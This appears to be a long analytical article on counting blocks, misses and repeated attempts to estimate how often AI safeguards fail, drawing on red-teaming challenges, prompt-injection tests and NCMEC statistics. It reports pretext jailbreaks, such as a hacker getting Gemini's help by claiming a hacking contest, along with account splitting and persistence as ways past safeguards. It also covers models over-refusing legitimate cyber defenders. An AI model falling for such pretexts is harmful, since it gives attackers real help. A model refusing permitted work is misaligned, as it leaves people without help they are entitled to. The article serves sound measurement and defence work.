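The block rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, in its composite of ten tests of economically useful work. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are consistent with the figure of less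 than 5% of sessions, because ordinary users ask about many other things. A new contract with a hospital chain could therefore raise a developer's block rate more than a new group of attackers would.

A change in the mix of models can also change the number of blocks. Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, while its successor, Opus 5.5, has biology classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When customers upgrade, some questions that were not logged under Opus 5 start to appear in the log. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If the charge works, people make fewer attempts, though they may want the same thing as before.

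### The 2025 surge in reports to NCMEC

Reports of child sexual abuse material show what can happen when the public sees a total without knowing how it came about. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse to which technology companies must report suspected material, began tracking reports connected with generative AI in 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

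The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reported that the "vast majority" of the 2025 total came from Amazon, which removed the material before training its models. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the reports to Amazon AI Services, which had been scanning data intended for that training. These reports contained nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. Amazon says it warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

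In the first half of 2025, Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports. The New York Times presented the total under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill later cited the article. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) traced the misunderstanding to a single checkbox on the reporting form, marked "Generative AI". A company could tick it for a newly generated image, a user's text prompt, or an old photograph found in training data. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It said its software had compared files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, using a deliberately "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives.

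The increase is much smaller without Amazon's reports. The other categories in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the total for 2024. It is fairer to remove Amazon from 2024 as well, when its AI division filed 30,759 reports. If the AI-related total included all of those, the rise was about ninefold. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That conclusion looks too strong for the year as a whole, because NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, includes more than 182,000 reports involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. Better detection by other companies may still account for part of the remaining rise.

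A change in counting can also make a total more accurate. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after a law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC considers the later figure more realistic and attributes the increase to the law. The new total is a better measure for 2025, but the twelvefold rise can't be used to estimate how fast trafficking grew. Similarly, a developer that improves its classifier may count hazardous requests much more accurately but no longer be able to compare the count with last year's.

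### When a change in blocks is an early warning

Still, a block log can help detect new threats. If neither the safeguard nor the product has changed, a sudden rise in blocks must come from a change in the requests. Security teams routinely use such signals, and under OpenAI's developer guide, an organization can face safeguard actions when suspicious cyber activity in its traffic exceeds defined thresholds. A team that waited for experts to label the traffic first could miss an attack in progress.

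Suppose hazardous requests double in the invented month, from 1,000 to 2,000, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Blocks rise by 950, or 16%, to about 6,900. If blocks occurred independently, the difference between two ordinary months would typically be about 109, the square root of twice 5,950. A rise of 950 is almost nine times that and would be hard to miss. Real blocks come in clusters, because one persistent user or one badly written program can cause dozens, so the ordinary variation is larger and the rise is a somewhat weaker warning.

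The developer would still have to find out what caused the rise. A 19% increase in false positives would add the same 950 blocks, and this could happen if more biology students use the model during exam season. The rise is a more informative warning if it is confined to a narrow topic or a few new accounts, because a reviewer can read those conversations within a day.

Block counts from two months are comparable only if the developer keeps the model, the classifier version, the threshold and the written policy the same. It also has to count the same unit on the same products, scan the same kinds of input, and apply the same rules for retries, fallbacks and verified users. Few developers will keep all of this fixed for long, and they shouldn't keep a bad classifier just to make the counts comparable. Dividing blocks by total requests corrects for growth in traffic, or for a suspension like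 Fable 5's, but not for a change in what people use the model for.

A practical alternative is to continue the old series by keeping the old classifier running silently, as a shadow deployment, on a sample of traffic after the new one takes over. Running both for only one month and then multiplying all later counts by the ratio between them can give badly wrong results. In the invented month, the original safeguard makes 5,950 blocks and the narrow-margin version makes 1,940, a ratio of 3.07. If hazardous requests then double, the new version makes 2,880 blocks, which the ratio converts to about 8,800, but the old safeguard would have made 6,900. A single ratio fails because the new version removed most of the false positives but hardly any of the correct blocks.

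A fall in blocks is harder to interpret than a rise, even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers can change their methods. If a new jailbreak spread and cut recall in the invented month from 95% to 60%, correct blocks would drop by 350, but total blocks would drop by only 6%. Missed dangerous requests would rise from 50 to 400. The developer would need evidence from outside the block log, such as a review of answered requests or a report from a tester, to distinguish that month from one in which fewer people had asked for anything dangerous.

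## Should a curious user or a tester count as a demand?

Malicious actors sent 400 of the 1,000 hazardous requests in the invented month. The other 600 came from curious users and testers, who asked for forbidden content but had no plan to hurt anyone with it. Whether those 600 count as demands depends on the definition.

Defining demand by content includes every hazardous request, whoever sends it, while defining it by purpose includes only hazardous requests whose sender would use the answer to do harm.

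| Invented month | Demands | Misses | Failure probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting by content | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Counting by purpose | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Defining a demand by the user's purpose instead of the request's content cuts the demand rate by 60% and doubles the failure probability, although the safeguard and the requests are the same. The number of misses changes much less, from 50 to 40. The main danger is mixing the definitions, which gives the wrong number of misses under either one. Multiplying the 1,000 content-based demands by the 10% purpose-based failure probability gives 100 misses, and multiplying the 400 purpose-based demands by the 5% content-based probability gives 20.

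The 400 is still not the number of genuine hazardous demands, because it counts every try separately and includes tries that would have brought no real help.

### Six hard cases

| Who sends the request | Demand by content? | Demand by purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A student asking out of curiosity | Yes | No |
| A paid tester | Yes | No |
| A hobbyist who publishes whatever gets through | Yes | No, but a reader may misuse the answer |
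| A vaccine researcher | Yes, if the developer's policy covers the work | No |
| A novelist | Yes, if the request is for working instructions | No |
| A malicious actor posing as any of these | Yes, if the policy covers the request | Yes, if anyone can tell |

A request for working bomb instructions is a demand by content even if a child typed it out of boredom. *MinorBench* (2025) examined school chatbot logs containing 282 prompts from a science class and 26,525 from several teachers' classes. Pupils had asked about stabbing other students, pickpocketing a teacher and building a bomb. Most of them were presumably curious or showing off, but the logs had no student identifiers, so the researchers could not learn anything about who had asked.

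A developer that counts requests by purpose can leave out those from its paid testers, much as reactor operators leave out preplanned tests. If it counts by content, the testers' requests belong in the total because the safeguard had to handle them like any others.

Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against, and that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5's classifiers block professional work of this kind by design, so blocking a vaccine researcher does not count as a false positive, even though it prevents no attack.

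Novelists complicate the count less than they seem to, because a scene about a poisoning rarely needs a working recipe. If a writer asks only for the victim's symptoms, the content of the request is probably harmless, and blocking it is an ordinary false positive.

Malicious actors who pose as legitimate users are the hardest to classify. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Google's model Gemini to find vulnerabilities on an already compromised system. Gemini declined, but it gave useful help after the hacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a competition in which people practise hacking. The hacker then opened many requests with the same story. An Iranian state-sponsored group told Gemini that it was working on a final university project or writing a paper. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February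 that hackers were still posing as researchers and contest players.

Google adds that the same prompts would have been benign if a real contestant had sent them. The content definition can therefore miss malicious requests. If a developer's policy allows help with contest problems, the hacker's request does not count as a demand, because its content is harmless. Every malicious request in the invented log is also hazardous, but some real malicious actors ask only for things that the safeguard is meant to allow.

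### What is known about the people who ask

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is one of the earliest detailed studies of people who attack language models. The researchers interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

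More than half attacked the models simply for fun. Many also described curiosity, or concern about what would happen if nobody exposed the weaknesses publicly. Some did it for work or hoped it would lead to a job, and many mentioned the social credit from posting a good result. Several played games with a set goal, such as getting the model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, suggest crimes or describe how to raise the dead. A safeguard against dangerous chemistry should block the methamphetamine recipe whatever the player's reason for wanting it, but it doesn't need to block instructions for raising the dead.

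None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to do harm. This is weak evidence about attackers in general because, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge, people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The researchers also recruited from communities that share their tricks openly, which a person planning a crime has good reason to avoid. The interviews show that harmless motives are common among enthusiasts, but they can't be used to estimate how many malicious actors work out of sight.

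*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a survey of ordinary users, found similar motives. The survey screened 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. About 28% had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Of the 351 people who reported ever having had a refusal, 231, or about two-thirds, had tried to get around one.

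Their reasons were spread almost evenly. People could choose more than one, and 129 chose exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 chose entertainment and 120 chose looking for specific information. Of the two people who wrote in other reasons, one was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The questionnaire had no option for wanting to do harm, and few people would have ticked it if it had. A fraudster who wanted a phishing email could truthfully have chosen "specific information". The survey also counted people rather than requests and did not establish what the chatbot had refused, so many of the refused requests may have been safe. Its findings make it plausible that curious users outnumber malicious ones in a block log, but they cannot support a specific figure such as the invented 600 to 400.

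Researchers know the senders' purpose in a few unusual datasets. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender doing legitimate work. The models refused 291 of them (12.2%), counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. A log of those 291 refusals would contain no genuine hazardous demands if demands are defined by the sender's purpose.

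The refusals followed the wording of the requests. Prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Students who explained that they were defenders, or that the work was for a competition, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who gave no explanation. When the researchers removed the explanations from refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

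These results and Google's cases suggest that a block is poor evidence of a user's purpose. Real defenders were refused more often when they truthfully explained themselves, and a hacker got help by lying about a contest.

Other studies of real conversations classify the text without determining the user's motive. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) ran dialogues with companion chatbots through OpenAI's moderation tool, which rated 26.78% of them as containing extremely harmful content. Users introduced such content first more often than the chatbots did. But the categories included harassment and sexual content, which have little to do with weapons or hacking, and a high score does not show whether the user was cruel, lonely or playing a role.

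Refusals can also have nothing to do with danger. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one refusal in 138 of 450 labelled programming conversations, though the way the researchers chose the conversations inflates that share. Some of these refusals came from models that could not do the task, for instance because they had no internet access. Counting phrases such as "as an AI language model, I cannot" would not distinguish these refusals from refusals to help with malware.

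A user's purpose sometimes fits no category that a labeller would think of. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, a clinician discussed a user who asked where to find methamphetamine. She said she would have asked what the person wanted from it, and gave the example of someone whose landlord would waive the rent in exchange for the drug. A reviewer reading a block log months later has only the original sentence and, unlike a clinician, can't ask a follow-up question or watch the user's reaction.

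### Count by content to test the safeguard

The main argument for counting by content is that the classifier has the same text to score whoever sends the request. If it lets through a tester's request for a nerve agent recipe, there is no reason to expect it to stop the same request from a poisoner. A developer that threw out the tester's result would lose evidence of a real weakness.

Content is also easier to judge than purpose. For *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked cybersecurity experts to label prompts by technical substance and ignore any stated purpose, because senders can lie about their intent. In one example, three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical actions with a different opening line. An expert following the labeling instructions would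 give both the same label.

Labelling requests by content is already common. For *WildGuard* (2024), a set of moderation tools and data, people judged whether the core of each request was harmful, even when the sender had disguised it. Their instructions did not include guessing who the sender was.

Content labels still involve judgment. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it. The number of demands by content depends on whether the developer decides that its safeguard should stop such requests. Linder and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, how often legitimate users would send a request. A request that defenders almost never make, such as collecting every password file in a company's storage and then deleting the access logs, is more suspicious than a routine scan. Their method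 judges content partly by who typically sends it, so it still takes purpose into account, averaged over many people.

They also admit that judging one prompt at a time can miss an attacker who splits a dangerous job into innocent-looking pieces. If each piece is harmless on its own, the content count would be zero even if the attacker finished the job.

### Count by purpose to estimate harm averted

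If nobody was going to be hurt, blocking the request averted no harm. A developer that claimed 950 averted harms in the invented month would be counting 590 blocks of curious users and testers. Only the other 360 blocks stopped a request from a malicious actor, and even 360 is too high a count of averted harms, because some of those actors got an answer on another try.

The sender's purpose matters because the same words can lead to different outcomes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) paired questions with a benign and a malicious scenario. In one malicious scenario, someone wants to recover deleted text messages from another person's phone to expose private conversations. People who have lost their own messages could ask the same question, and refusing them protects nobody.

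The best argument against leaving out the other 600 requests is that answers can spread. A hobbyist who gets a working recipe and posts it online may give it to somebody who will use it. Let q be the chance that an answer to a curious user or tester would have reached a malicious person who could not easily have found it elsewhere. The number of blocks that kept an answer from a malicious person, directly or through somebody else, is then:

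360 + 590 × q

The total is about 366 if q is 1% and 419 if q is 10%. Blocking curious users and testers would matter as much as blocking malicious actors only if q were about 61%, which seems far too high for a group made up mostly of people amusing themselves in private. But q could be much higher for the few who publish everything, so a developer worried about spread should give those people extra weight rather than count all 600 requests in full.

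A published jailbreak may do more harm than a published answer, because other people can use it to ask their own questions. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed had received a complaint that publicizing jailbreaks was turning them into a craze. But publication also alerts developers, who update their models, and the interviewees found that jailbreaks soon stopped working. Whether an enthusiast's post does more good than harm depends on whether developers act on it before people who would misuse it.

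A developer should count requests by content to measure how well its safeguard recognizes and stops forbidden content. To measure how much harm the safeguard prevented, it should count them by purpose, with an allowance for answers that get passed on. The content count is easier to make and will probably be the one developers publish, but it is not an estimate of attacks stopped.

### Testers can push the failure probability up or down

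Counting by content determines which requests to include, but the failure probability still depends on who sent them. In the invented month, the safeguard missed 10 of the 600 requests from curious users and testers (1.7%) and 40 of the 400 from malicious actors (10%). The overall figure of 5% is the average of these two rates, weighted by how many requests each group sent.

Idle users lower the average miss rate because most of them ask plainly and give up quickly. Suppose a social media joke about tricking the model into explaining a bomb led curious people to send another 1,000 hazardous requests, with the same 1.7% miss rate. The developer would then record about 67 misses among 2,000 hazardous requests, and the failure probability would fall from 5% to 3.3%, even though malicious actors would still get through 10% of the time.

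Skilled testers have the opposite effect. In the table, the malicious actors are the same as before, and only the skill of the other 600 senders changes.

| Invented senders of the other 600 requests | Their misses | All misses | Failure probability by content | For malicious actors only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly idle, as in the original month | 10 | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| As skilled as the malicious actors | 60 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
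| Expert testers who succeed 30% of the time | 180 | 220 | 22% | 10% |

The overall figure is half the figure for malicious actors with idle senders in the log, and more than double it with experts. A developer that did not know which kind of people sent the requests would not know whether to correct the figure up or down.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by type of tester, from expert attackers and scientists to paid crowdworkers and members of the public. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. Most had jailbroken language models before, and some worked full time finding security flaws for rewards. Their success rate would be a poor estimate of a student's, and perhaps of a typical criminal's.

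Skill seems to help people get around AI safeguards. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with 92 people, as summarized by Inie and colleagues, participants without special training could do it, but those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

Success also depends on the defence. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. These are shares of players who succeeded after any number of tries, so they are not comparable with the 10% of single requests that get through in the invented log.

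Nobody knows exactly where real malicious actors fall on this scale. The hacker in Google's report needed only a simple lie about a contest, and the Iranian group carelessly pasted a script that revealed its own server address and encryption key. Google could describe only the people it caught, and careless attackers are easier to catch, so these cases are weak evidence that attackers in general are less skilled than the best testers. A developer that replaced expert testers' results with those of known attackers could therefore underestimate the failure probability.

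## How should repeated attempts by one person be counted?

In the invented month, the safeguard missed 10% of the 400 malicious requests, but it failed at least once against 8 (40%) of the 20 people who sent them. Both figures are correct failure probabilities, the first per request and the second per person.

An analyst can choose between at least five units:

| Unit | What counts as one | Malicious activity in the invented month |
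|---|---|---:|
| Request | One message to the model and the answer to it | 400 |
| Session | One conversation or unbroken stretch of work | 80, if each person had four sessions of five tries |
| Account | One login, or one key for a customer's software | 20, if each person had one account |
| Actor | One person | 20 |
| Campaign | All tries by an actor or group towards one hazardous end | 20, if each person worked alone towards one end |

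The failure probability per session depends on how the misses were distributed across sessions. If each of the eight successful people got their five answers in a single session, 8 of the 80 sessions contained a miss, or 10%. If each got at least one answer in every session, 32 of the 80 did, or 40%.

The demand rate and the failure probability must use the same unit and the same definition of a demand. For example, multiplying 400 requests by the 40% failure probability per person gives 160, which is not a valid count of either requests or people. Before counting in any unit, a developer should remove requests that software resent automatically, because nobody decided to send them.

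### The chance of getting through at least once

Suppose that every try has the same chance p of getting past the safeguard, and that no try affects another. (Here p no longer stands for prevalence.) One try fails with a chance of 1 − p, two tries both fail with a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k tries all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one try gets through, so:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

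If 2% of attempts succeed and someone makes 50, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Multiplying 50 by 2% gives 1, which is the average number of successes, not the probability of succeeding at least once. The average is 1 even though some people never succeed, because others succeed more than once.

If each try has the same 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after 10 tries and 87% after 100. A safeguard that stops 98% of tries is weak protection against somebody who can keep trying. When the chance per try is small, halving the number of tries a person can make helps almost as much as halving that chance. A developer can therefore lower the failure probability per actor by suspending persistent offenders early, even without improving its classifier.

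### Why the formula fails in the invented month

At 10% a try and 20 tries each, the formula predicts that 88% of the malicious actors (17 or 18 of the 20) would get through at least once. Only 8 did. If the tries had been independent, with the same chance of success for everyone, a result that low would occur less than once in a million such months.

The formula fails because it applies the average success rate of 10% to actors whose rates differ. Eight people succeeded on 40 of their 160 tries, or 25%, while the other twelve failed on all 240 of theirs. If these rates are their chances on each try, the formula predicts that nearly all of the eight and none of the twelve will succeed at least once in 20 tries. That gives a total of about eight people, as in the log.

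The same thing happens whenever some people are better at getting through than others. A skilled person's second and third successes add to the number of misses but not to the number of people who got through. If everyone makes the same number of tries and each person's chance of success stays constant across tries, the formula gives an upper limit on the share of people who succeed.

But a person's chance may not stay constant, because people learn from each block. A developer that measured p only on first tries could underestimate how many people eventually get through.

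The safeguard, or even the model, can also change between tries from the same account. OpenAI says on its help pages that many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger additional checks on every request from an account, even those on other subjects. New risky activity prolongs the checks. OpenAI may also offer to send a delayed request to a faster, less capable model that does not use these checks.

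People also stop when they have what they want. In the invented month everyone made 20 tries. If each of the eight had instead stopped at the first success, they would have needed four tries on average at a 25% chance per try, and would have sent about 32 requests in total instead of 160. The log would then contain 272 malicious requests and 8 misses, so the failure probability per request would be 3% instead of 10%, even though the same eight people got through.

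### How much information 400 requests contain

A pollster who asks 20 people the same question 20 times each has not polled 400 people. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tries per actor, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two tries by the same actor. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than the results of tries by two different actors, and 1 if each actor either always succeeds or always fails.

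The design effect formula comes from adding variances, which measure how much a result varies by chance. If one try has variance v, the sum of m independent tries has variance m × v. A correlation of ρ between tries adds ρ × v for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the total m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance.

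With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. Dividing 400 by 6.7 gives about 60, so the 400 requests contain as much information about the failure probability as 60 independent ones. The usual 95% margin of error around the 10% grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 8.

The ρ of 0.3 is an assumption, though it could fit the invented month. If each actor's success rate is treated as their true chance of getting an answer, ρ would be about 0.3 when one of the eight got 14 of the 40 answers and the other seven got three or four each. If all eight got five answers each, ρ would be about 0.17, and the 400 requests would count as about 96.

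More tries from the same people add little information. If each of the 20 actors made 200 tries instead of 20, the log would contain 4,000 malicious requests, but with ρ at 0.3 they would provide only as much information as 66 independent requests. Keeping the original 20 tries per actor and adding 20 new actors who also made 20 each would raise that number to 119. In a real log, some people also make more tries than others, which usually lowers the equivalent number of independent requests further, because one person with a thousand tries can dominate the average.

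### What Anthropic's two red-teaming results count

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by its first-generation classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four participants cleared all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on every question.

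Anthropic counted only the 339 participants who had passed at least one question, to measure the system against attackers with some experience. In all, 13,960 users tried the challenge, in more than 800,000 chats. The four who finished are 1.2% of the 339 but only 0.03% of all users. For the easier goal of passing at least one question, the success rate is 2.4% among all users and 100% among the 339, who were selected for having done so.

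Dividing the four successful participants by 300,000 chats gives one success per 75,000 chats. This figure understates the chance that a chat produced a forbidden answer, because the 339 participants must have obtained at least 339 such answers between them. "Participant" is also an imprecise unit, as one of the four was a team of two.

All four participants who cleared the last level did so on the sixth and seventh days, so the failure probability per participant would have been zero had the challenge ended after five. Persistence probably helped participants more than it would help a criminal, because they got quick automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. On its real service, the company could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and then fix the weakness they had found.

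Cunningham and colleagues reported high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries because some systems had received much more testing than others, which made the raw counts a poor comparison. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers competing for bounties made about 198,000 attempts on the second-generation system and found one such vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand.

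The 0.005 counts only completed attacks and leaves out any that answered five questions or fewer, so it is not the chance that a query gets a hazardous answer. The successful attack took 30 hours to find, and the person who found it could presumably have reused it with far better odds than one in 198,000. For the denominator, Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else.

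A single success is also too few to establish that the new system is better. At the old system's rate, testers would find three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes the discoveries are independent, so the uncertainty is larger if a few skilled testers make most of them. Testers also found four jailbreaks that got the old system to answer all eight questions and none that did so for the new one, but at the old rate they would have found only about one in the new system on average.

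The comparison may understate the improvement. Testers of the newer system received sample questions with the grading criteria, which improved their submissions, so each query may have been a more serious test.

### Success after 1, 10 and 100 tries

Some tests allow an attacker a fixed number of tries and report how success grows with more tries. Anthropic uses them for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Here the attacker is an outsider rather than the user, but repeated tries raise the same counting problem.

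The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 tries would have been 99%.

In May 2026, Anthropic published further results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that describes the model's testing. On a Gray Swan test with 19 scenarios, attackers succeeded within 100 tries 9.6% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 14.4% of the time when it did not. Anthropic has since retired that test because its models were close to a perfect score. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer test with 28 scenarios and reports how often attackers succeeded within 15 tries.

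The table compares some of these results with the rates that independent tries would give.

| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding test | 7.03% | 57.5% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
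| Claude Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The rows don't rank companies fairly because, on the newer test, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested rivals' models through public services that may have had some. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

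In every row, repeated tries succeeded less often than the formula predicts. The main reason is probably that the test scenarios differ, much as the actors do in the invented month. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, attackers made 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. About 15 tries (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them, according to the formula.

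The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the same kind of test on Opus 4.8, additional safeguards cut the share of successful tries from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. One scenario had no successes in 200 tries without the safeguards but had one with them. Anthropic did not consider the rise statistically significant, and one success in 200 tries is only weak evidence that the safeguards made anything worse.

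Anthropic also notes that real attackers seldom get this many tries, because each one raises the risk of detection. A success rate after 100 tries is relevant only if the developer would let someone make 100 tries. If accounts typically lose access after 15 tries, the rate after 15 is a better guide, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

### When accounts do not match people

A developer sees activity by account, so it can't always tell when repeated attempts come from the same person. OpenAI can track behaviour across products, and it plans for activity in Codex to affect the checks on the same account in ChatGPT. This links a person's attempts only if they use the same account for both products.

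Suppose each of the 20 malicious actors in the invented month splits their 20 tries evenly between two accounts. A developer that treats accounts as people now sees 40 actors who make 10 tries each, so the apparent demand rate doubles. If the eight successful people each got through on only one account, the failure probability per account is 8 in 40, or 20%. If they each got through on both, it stays at 40%. Splitting tries also makes each account look less persistent, so a safeguard that reacts to a high volume of flagged requests may react later or not at all.

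Business accounts cause the opposite error. A company may have a thousand employees behind one account, or resell the model to customers the developer never sees. If 20 employees each ask one forbidden question out of curiosity, the account's record looks like one person trying 20 times, and suspending the account would punish the whole company.

Linking accounts to one person is partly guesswork. Two accounts that share a payment card and send the same unusual text within an hour probably belong to one person or group, but strangers may also send identical text if they copy a published jailbreak. Joining different people's accounts makes the demand rate too low, and failing to join one person's accounts makes it too high. A developer could count once with every account separate and again with all plausible matches joined, then publish both totals. If the totals are close, the linking hardly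 affects the count. For business accounts, the customer's own user identifiers would help, if the customer supplies them and the developer is allowed to keep them.

Monthly reporting causes a similar problem. Someone who starts on 28 June and gets through on 3 July is one successful actor, but would be counted as a failed actor in June and a successful one in July. Counting each campaign in the month it began would avoid this, but would mean revising old figures.

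### Choosing the unit

Requests are the right unit for testing a classifier, because a classifier works on text and a developer can run two versions on the same requests and compare their misses. The margin of error should still account for repeated attempts by the same people. Sessions are better for measuring how often the safeguard interrupts ordinary work, because three blocks in one conversation disrupt one user's work once, rather than the work of three users. Accounts suit decisions about access, because a developer can suspend or investigate an account.

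A developer has to count actors to learn what share of malicious people got hazardous help. It should count campaigns to estimate how often people set out to do harm and how often the safeguard fails to stop them. The two counts differ when one person pursues two separate ends, or when several people pursue the same one. The China-linked hacker who sent Gemini many requests with the same story about a contest made many demands if each request counts as one, but probably only one if each campaign does. The invented month contains at most 20 genuine hazardous demands when counted by campaign.

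Counting campaigns takes much more work and leaves few events to count. Even if the 20 actors were a random sample of such people, 8 successes would be consistent with a true failure probability anywhere between about 19% and 64%. Treating the 400 requests as independent gives a narrower range, but that precision is false, so counting campaigns instead loses no real information.

A better objection is that counting a campaign as one event ignores how much help the actor received. A single answer may be enough to write a fraudulent email but not to carry out a long laboratory procedure. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 participants got at least one answer and four got all eight. Suppose the malicious actors in the invented month each needed at least five answers. If the 40 misses were spread evenly over the eight actors who got through, all eight had enough, and the failure probability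 per actor is 40%. If one actor got 14 answers and the others got three or four each, only that actor had enough, and the failure probability is 5%. Anyone reporting a failure probability per actor or per campaign therefore needs to state how much help counts as getting through.

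## What happens to a failure probability computed from blocks?

Calculating a failure probability requires a count of failures, which a block log does not contain because it records only blocked requests. Someone relying on the log alone would divide zero misses by 5,950 blocks and conclude that the safeguard never fails, although it let through 50 of 1,000 hazardous requests in the invented month.

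The developer has to learn of misses from another source, such as a tester, a police inquiry, a post on social media or a reviewer who reads a sample of answered requests. These sources rarely find every miss. Let d be the share of all misses that somebody finds. If d is 10%, the developer in the invented month knows of 5 misses and has no sign of the other 45 in its log.

Researchers in medicine and machine learning have studied the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms, describes two versions of it. "Selective labels" arise when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. "Verification bias" arises in diagnostic medicine when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients. If only people who screen positive get the definitive test, nobody finds the sick people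 the screening missed, so the screening seems to catch every case. A safeguard likewise seems to catch every hazardous request if reviewers read only the blocked conversations.

### How large the error is

Let M be the number of misses, B the number of blocks and π the precision, the share of blocks that stopped a hazardous request. A developer that knows of d × M misses and counts every block as a demand gets:

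naive failure probability = dM / (dM + B)

The true figure, for demands defined by content, uses all the misses and only the correct blocks:

true failure probability = M / (M + πB)

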